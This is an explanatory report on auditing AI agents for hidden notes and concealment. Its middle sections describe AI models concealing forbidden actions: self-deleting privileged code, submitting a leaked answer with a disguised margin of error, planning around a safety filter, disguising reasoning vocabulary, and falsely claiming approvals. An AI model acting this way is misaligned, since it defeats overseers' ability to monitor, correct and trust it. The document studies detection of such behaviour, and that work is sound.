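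An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. The auditor records activations at several tokens, gives each one to the verbalizer, and looks for ideas that recur in the descriptions. This can reveal knowledge that nobody thought to build a probe for, but the verbalizer may also invent details. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported only if the descriptions mention it consistently, especially across several tokens.

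Anthropic's work on whether models suspect they are being tested gives some idea of how far to trust these readings. The verbalizer found signs of suspicion in about 0.3% of the model's turns in ordinary coding work and 7.6% in simulated audits. In most of the audit turns with these signs, the model had not mentioned any suspicion. The higher rate in audits is what one would expect if the readings reflect something real. However, a probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so an auditor's conclusions about many transcripts could have depended on which of the two they used.

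### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can test whether an audit works by planting a secret in a model and asking people who don't know it to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, but the test was demanding. It was the only one of Anthropic's major auditing exercises up to April 2026 in which the company had worked extensively to make the secret hard to discover.

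Human audits are difficult to repeat because auditors can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces the human auditors with the investigator agent and provides 56 target models, all based on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

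The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some targets on example conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected those answers and had another model rewrite them to remove the disclosures. They trained half of the targets to imitate the rewritten answers, and the other half with a method that also penalised the original ones. The second method was better at preventing new disclosures.

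The investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each target 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools besides ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
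| Any one of those three methods without a helper | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The black-box tools helped most, but only when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without the helper, the investigator often failed to use the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

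White-box tools helped with some targets. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one behaviour in that group, scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs using chat alone, eight using features from a sparse autoencoder, and 14 using descriptions of activations. Prefilling with a helper succeeded in 15.

The investigator could also misread good evidence. One target wrote programs that gave the right answers only to the known test cases. The autoencoder picked out features about programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Changing the targets' activations to make them more honest did harm because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. A confession obtained this way is therefore poor evidence unless something else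 confirms it.

Training against disclosure made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the targets had learned from documents and received the milder version of this training. When the targets had learned from conversations and received the stronger version, the investigator succeeded in only 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The stronger version gave much less protection to targets that had learned from documents. Text completion with a helper still exposed 82.6% of them, compared with 86.6% after the milder version, perhaps because a model that has learned its secret from documents tends to repeat it when writing a document.

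These rates may overstate or understate how often auditors would find secrets that models acquire on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the kind of training they used changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make its effects easier to find than a tendency that developed gradually. The investigator was also told that every target had a secret, and it had ten guesses. On the other hand, the researchers trained the targets not to confess, and a model whose secret arose by accident may not have had such training. Haiku 4.5 is also a much weaker investigator than the best models available in late 2026. Only one of the 14 behaviours involved hidden messages, so the benchmark mostly measures how well auditors find secret habits, not stored information.

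Another Anthropic exercise comes much closer to the problem of hidden storage. Anthropic trained a model to add bugs to code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. Its pre-release audit did not detect this behaviour, although Anthropic had not trained the model to hide it when asked. All of Anthropic's earlier exercises of this kind had succeeded, but finding other planted secrets did not show that the audit could find this one. Anthropic's monitoring of agents at work does detect the behaviour when it occurs. An audit made up of fresh conversations would never meet the condition, so auditors who question an agent should also load its real memory files and continue its real projects.

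### Cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest published evidence of concealment that researchers did not deliberately induce comes from the development of Mythos Preview. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it.

In one coding session, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with extra privileges and wrote that code to delete itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave the plausible reason that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. But as the model ran the cleanup, features labelled as strategic manipulation became active, and the verbalizer produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for that step. A feature associated with concealed or deceptive actions was also active while the model wrote the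 line that triggered the code.

In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests an accident. After the answer appeared, features associated with cheating became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that, as it wrote in its reasoning, it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". A careful reader of that reasoning could have found the cover-up without looking at activations.

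Anthropic concludes from the features that these early versions were aware of deceiving people, even where their text left this unclear. The evidence for some awareness is good, because several methods agreed and the features became active at the relevant moments. But a feature's label is a researcher's interpretation. In a third session, a safety filter blocked the model from adding a setting that would remove permission checks, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for secrecy and breaking rules were active, yet the verbalizer's output described the model as treating its plan as legitimate. Anthropic interprets these features as a sign that the model was getting around a check, but not that it considered this wrong.

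A feature's label also doesn't predict what the feature will do. In a session where the model was searching for login credentials, researchers strengthened a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". The model then searched for credentials less often because it stopped and refused more often.

Researchers already knew about these cover-ups when they studied them. The results show that certain features can be active during concealment, but not how often the same features are active during innocent work or how many cover-ups a monitor based on them would miss. The method also requires an accurate transcript. If an agent has altered its transcript, as some did in the July 2026 incident, replaying it could produce misleading activations.

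Anthropic's main evidence on how common cover-ups were comes from a different system, which monitors text. A Claude model reads records of the company's internal use afterwards and flags suspicious ones for further checks. This monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version of Mythos Preview. The count includes only what the monitor caught, and Anthropic says the rate may be higher in other kinds of work.

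The company had also tested an early version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The testing did not reveal the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only through monitored use. Like the exercise with the memory file, this suggests that an operator should keep monitoring an agent after it has passed an audit.

An auditor cannot tell from a feature or a verbalizer where information is stored. If a concealment feature became active while the invoicing agent was updating a delivery note, the auditor would know which step to examine. But the account numbers might be in that note, in another file the agent had just read, or on an outside service. The agent might also be concealing a mistake and have stored nothing. The auditor could rerun the step several times, removing a different file each time, to see whether the feature stays inactive, but would still have to find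 and decode whatever was in the file.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has since reported similar but mostly milder behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, again mentions rare cases in which the model hid the evidence after using a workaround. Monitoring also found self-deleting scripts in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's outputs, but no case in which the model had hidden such a script from the user. In the example Anthropic describes, the model left a note in a memory file about removing the script in a later session and told the user what it had done. The technique resembles the earlier cover-up, but the example is poor evidence of concealment because the model told the user.

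In one case of real disguise, several copies of Mythos 5 were accidentally sharing a working folder and began shutting down each other's programs. Some copies gave their programs misleading names to protect them. Some also decided to use a "disguised vocabulary" in their reasoning because they wrongly believed a keyword filter was causing the shutdowns.

For this model, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training and examined the suspicious ones with a newer kind of verbalizer. In one transcript, a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's history and copied part of it, but did not mention this in its report to the user. The verbalizer's output described reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice" rather than just an attempt to match the grader. Anthropic warns that such descriptions are not reliable readings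 of a model's thoughts.

Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 states that monitoring found no attempts to evade oversight but did find occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude models would report that they had seen data they were not supposed to use. Mythos 5 failed to report it in about a quarter of the cases where it had seen such data, even when explicitly instructed to. All the Claude models were less likely to mention using the data if their instructions called this cheating. But when Anthropic asked them directly afterwards, they acknowledged it in the vast majority of cases. An auditor should therefore ask the agent directly before turning to more expensive methods. A denial should not be treated as proof, however, since the AuditBench targets learned to deny their secrets.

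## What an alarm or a clean search is worth

After a test flags or passes a disk, the probability that the disk holds hidden data depends on the test's error rates and on how common hidden data is among the disks tested. For AI agents, auditors rarely know the error rates or how common hidden data is.

### Bayes' rule

Let $H$ mean that a disk has a hidden volume and $A$ that the test raises an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden volume after an alarm:

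$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A \mid H)\,P(H) + P(A \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

$P(H)$ is the base rate, $P(A \mid H)$ is the recall and $P(A \mid \text{not } H)$ is the false positive rate. The result is the test's precision.

In the 2021 snapshot experiment, the classifier detected 93.7% of half-gigabyte hidden volumes, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. Suppose an examiner uses it on 10,000 disks.

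| Disks with a hidden volume | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 469 | 38 | 92% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 40 | 19% |

Fredrickson and colleagues measured a precision of 93.4%, close to the value in the first row, because 5% of their test disks had hidden volumes. An examiner at a border crossing should expect lower precision, because hidden volumes are probably much rarer there.

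Alarms in the second row are still useful because they narrow the search from 10,000 disks to 49. About one in five of those 49 has a hidden volume, compared with one in a thousand overall. But an examiner who accused all 49 owners would be wrong about 40 of them.

The same rule works for a clean result. For the smallest hidden volumes in the experiment, recall was only 0.68, so the classifier missed 32%. With a base rate of 5%,

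$$P(H \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.32 \times 0.05}{0.32 \times 0.05 + 0.996 \times 0.95} \approx 0.017$$

The clean test lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.7%. If other evidence had already put the probability at 50%, the same clean test would lower it only to 24%.

These error rates come from simulated disks, and nobody has published comparable ones for concealed notes in deployed agents. The base rate of such notes is also a guess. The nearest figure comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions. The study's severe cases included agents that merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Anthropic's monitoring, by contrast, found clear cover-ups in fewer than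 one in a million Claude Code transcripts.

The two figures measure different behaviour, and neither measures hidden storage. With the classifier's error rates, 83% of alarms would be real at a base rate of 2%, but only about one in 4,300 would be real at a base rate of one in a million. An auditor who has to guess the base rate should therefore report the result for several values.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

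Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to software that watches computers for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 20 of the million records relate to an intrusion. Even software that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

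Better recall improves precision only a little. At that false positive rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions still has a precision of 58%. A higher false positive rate reduces precision much more. If the software examines the records in blocks of ten and wrongly flags one block in a thousand, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to the alarms long before that point. He cited research on power stations and factories which suggests that operators stop trusting an alarm when about half its warnings are false.

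Several of the detectors he reviewed had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Those detectors date from the 1990s, so their error rates are weak evidence about current software, but the arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

A clean result can also sound better than it is when almost everything tested is clean. On Axelsson's network, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly. An auditor who calls a file that passed the test "almost certainly clean" may be right only because nearly all files are clean. Reporting how much the test changed that probability is more informative.

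Suppose the invoicing agent wrote 2,000 files in a month and hid a note in one of them. A test with a recall of 0.937 and a false positive rate of 0.004 would probably flag that file, along with about eight that have nothing hidden in them. Someone could read all nine in an afternoon. A company with a thousand such agents would have about 8,000 false alarms a month, and perhaps only a handful of real cases.

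### Why a monitor's count is a minimum

If people check every case that a monitor flags and keep only the real ones, their count may be too low, because the monitor can miss cases, but it won't be too high. An unchecked count of alarms can be far too high, as in the example above, where the classifier raised 49 alarms for ten hidden volumes.

An auditor who knows the recall can estimate the true total by dividing the confirmed count by it. For example, 469 confirmed finds at a recall of 0.937 suggest a total of about 500. Without a reliable recall figure, the confirmed count is only a minimum.

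Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

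Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

The second search is much better evidence than the first, partly because it found the four known incidents again, which tested the search itself. But four incidents are a small test, since a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, and Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts in which the software detected no signs of internet access.

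Two separate searches of the same material can be used to estimate roughly how many hidden notes both missed. Suppose one search finds 30 notes, another finds 20, and 12 notes are on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 30, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all the notes. Its 20 notes would then be 40% of a total of about 50. The searches found 38 different notes between them, which leaves about 12 still hidden. This method, called capture–recapture, underestimates the total if both searches tend to find the same easy notes.

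### Tests that fail together

Digital searches often miss the same things each time they are run. Lyle, Guttman and colleagues (2022) reviewed the scientific basis of digital forensics for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Digital Investigation Techniques*. They distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which occur every time a particular condition is met. For instance, a keyword search that can't expand compressed files will miss the keyword in every compressed file, however many times it is run. They argue that digital tools mostly make systematic errors, so an analysis of what can go wrong is more informative than a single error rate.

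A recall of 60% can therefore mean that the test has a 60% chance of finding any given note, or that it finds most notes of some kinds and none of others. The difference matters when an auditor combines tests.

Suppose three tests each find 60% of hidden notes. If they fail independently, all three miss a note with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$, so together they find about 94%. Now suppose that 30% of the notes are too short for any of the tests to detect, and that each test independently has a six-in-seven chance of finding any other note. Each test still finds 60% overall, but together they find only about 70%.

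| Clean results, starting from a 5% base rate | Probability that a note remains |
|---|---|
| One test | 2.1% |
| Three tests that fail independently | 0.3% |
| Three tests that all miss short notes | 1.6% |

The table assumes that the tests raise no false alarms. In the last row, the second and third tests have added very little.

Tests are likely to share a weakness if they all rely on the same transcript, or if one language model interprets all the evidence, as in METR's investigation of the July incident. An auditor gains more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as a search of the files and a log, kept by a separate process, of what the agent wrote. To find out whether two tests have the same blind spots, the auditor could plant several kinds of harmless notes and record which ones each test misses.

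### Adversaries who adapt

An error rate describes the cases researchers used to measure it. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Detection rates fell sharply when the detectors faced attacks they had not seen before. False positive rates did not rise, but he suspected this was only because the organisers had introduced new attacks without changing the ordinary network traffic, so the detectors never encountered unfamiliar but innocent activity.

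Fredrickson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their classifier, which relies on a single measurement. Designers of a new storage system could change the pattern it measures, and the recall of 0.937 would then apply only to the old system. Examiners could respond by measuring more. They also gain some advantage by keeping their methods private, because a designer who doesn't know what they measure has to imitate ordinary use in every respect.

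Researchers who study attacks against machine learning have run into the same problem. Dimgba and Williams cite guidance from that field that a defence tested only against fixed attacks can look stronger than it is.

An agent may become harder to catch without planning to. If a developer retrains a model whenever a monitor catches bad behaviour, the kinds that the monitor misses are more likely to survive. The monitor's recall then falls even though the monitor hasn't changed.

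New models can also make old figures unreliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening in the models AISI tested before release. Recall measured on an earlier model may therefore overstate recall on its successor.

### How reliable examiners are

Examiners also make mistakes when they interpret evidence, but few studies have measured how often. The NIST review found that digital forensics rests on "a firm foundation based in computer science", and that most of the more than 250 tools NIST had tested had only minor anomalies. The review assessed the techniques but not how well examiners use them.

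The review warns that two examiners may find different parts of the relevant evidence, because there are often several ways to search for it. It also says that changes made to mislead an examiner may be hard to detect and that finding them depends on the examiner's skill.

In a separate NIST study, examiners from different laboratories analysed mobile phones and personal computers. Too few took part to support statistically significant conclusions. According to Lyle and colleagues, the results showed that examiners could answer difficult questions about such devices, but this does not establish how often examiners get the answers wrong.

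Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested bias and consistency more directly in an experiment published in 2021. They gave 53 examiners the same evidence file but told them different things about the case. Examiners given information that suggested the suspect was innocent recorded the fewest traces. Even examiners with the same information often disagreed about what they had found and what it meant.

A reviewer who has already heard that an invoicing agent is hiding account numbers may see a code in an ordinary delivery note. This is a good reason to have at least two reviewers examine an agent's files separately, without telling them what anyone else found or suspects.

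### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The review centred on the difference between a reassuring conclusion and a test that supports it. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by acting on goals their developers did not intend. Its argument includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

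Anthropic supports the second claim partly with its experience of earlier models, which helps set the base rate in Bayes' rule, and partly with its assessment of the current ones, which is the test.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

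It is consistent to accept the conclusion and doubt the test. Another form of Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{high risk} \mid \text{clean})}{P(\text{low risk} \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{high risk})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{low risk})} \times \frac{P(\text{high risk})}{P(\text{low risk})}$$

Suppose an assessment finds nothing serious 99% of the time when the risk is low and 90% of the time when it is high. A clean result then multiplies the odds of high risk by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which reduces them by only about 9%. Anyone who believes the risk is low after such a result must be relying mostly on other evidence.

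For METR, that evidence was the models' limited capabilities, and those limits may not last. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's argument without testing its monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review.

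### How to word a finding

After an alarm, an auditor should claim only what the evidence supports. A record of the test is enough to say "The test flagged this file". To say "This file contains hidden information", the auditor must decode the file or show that the agent's behaviour depends on something in it that other readers can't see. To say "The agent concealed this information", the auditor also needs evidence that the agent hid it on purpose.

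Interpreting a clean search requires similar care. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) divides a developer's claim that its monitors would notice a rogue agent into six smaller claims, which independent evaluators working inside the company could test. Three of these are that the monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents internally, that they can detect a rogue agent, and that they can be trusted. An auditor's finding also depends on where the auditor looked, what the tests could detect, and whether the agent could have interfered with the records or tools.

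The wordings below go from the easiest to justify to the hardest.

| Finding | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "We found no concealed notes in these places with these tests." | A list of the places, dates, tests and settings, and confirmation that the tests ran properly |
| "These tests would probably have found notes of these kinds in these places." | Recall measured on similar notes planted among this agent's own files, and evidence that the agent did not alter the files or adapt to the tests |
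| "Fewer than 1% of the agent's files contain notes of these kinds." | A large enough random sample of the files, and a known recall |
| "The agent probably kept no concealed notes during this period." | A search of every likely location, including outside services, independent records of what the agent wrote, and a stated base rate with reasons for it |
| "No concealed state exists." | A complete list of possible locations, complete records that the agent could not alter, and tests that never miss |

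To support the third wording, an auditor with a perfect test would have to examine about 300 randomly chosen files and find nothing. If 1% of the files contained notes, the chance of that result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. With a recall of 0.68, the auditor would need about 440 files. Such a sample supports a statement about how common notes are, but it is a poor way to look for a single note. If the agent had 60,000 files and only one contained a note, a random sample of 300 would have a 1 in 200 chance of including it.

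A company that wants to know whether its agent is safe to keep using will usually want the fourth wording. That wording requires judgement, because the base rate has to come from somewhere other than the search. The auditor should state the probability before and after the search, and which assumption would change the later figure most. If nobody can give a reason for the starting figure, the evidence supports nothing stronger than the second wording.

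A clean search can't show that an agent has no concealed state, because some messages hidden in text can't be detected from the text alone, and a search of the agent's files can't reveal anything stored in the model's weights.
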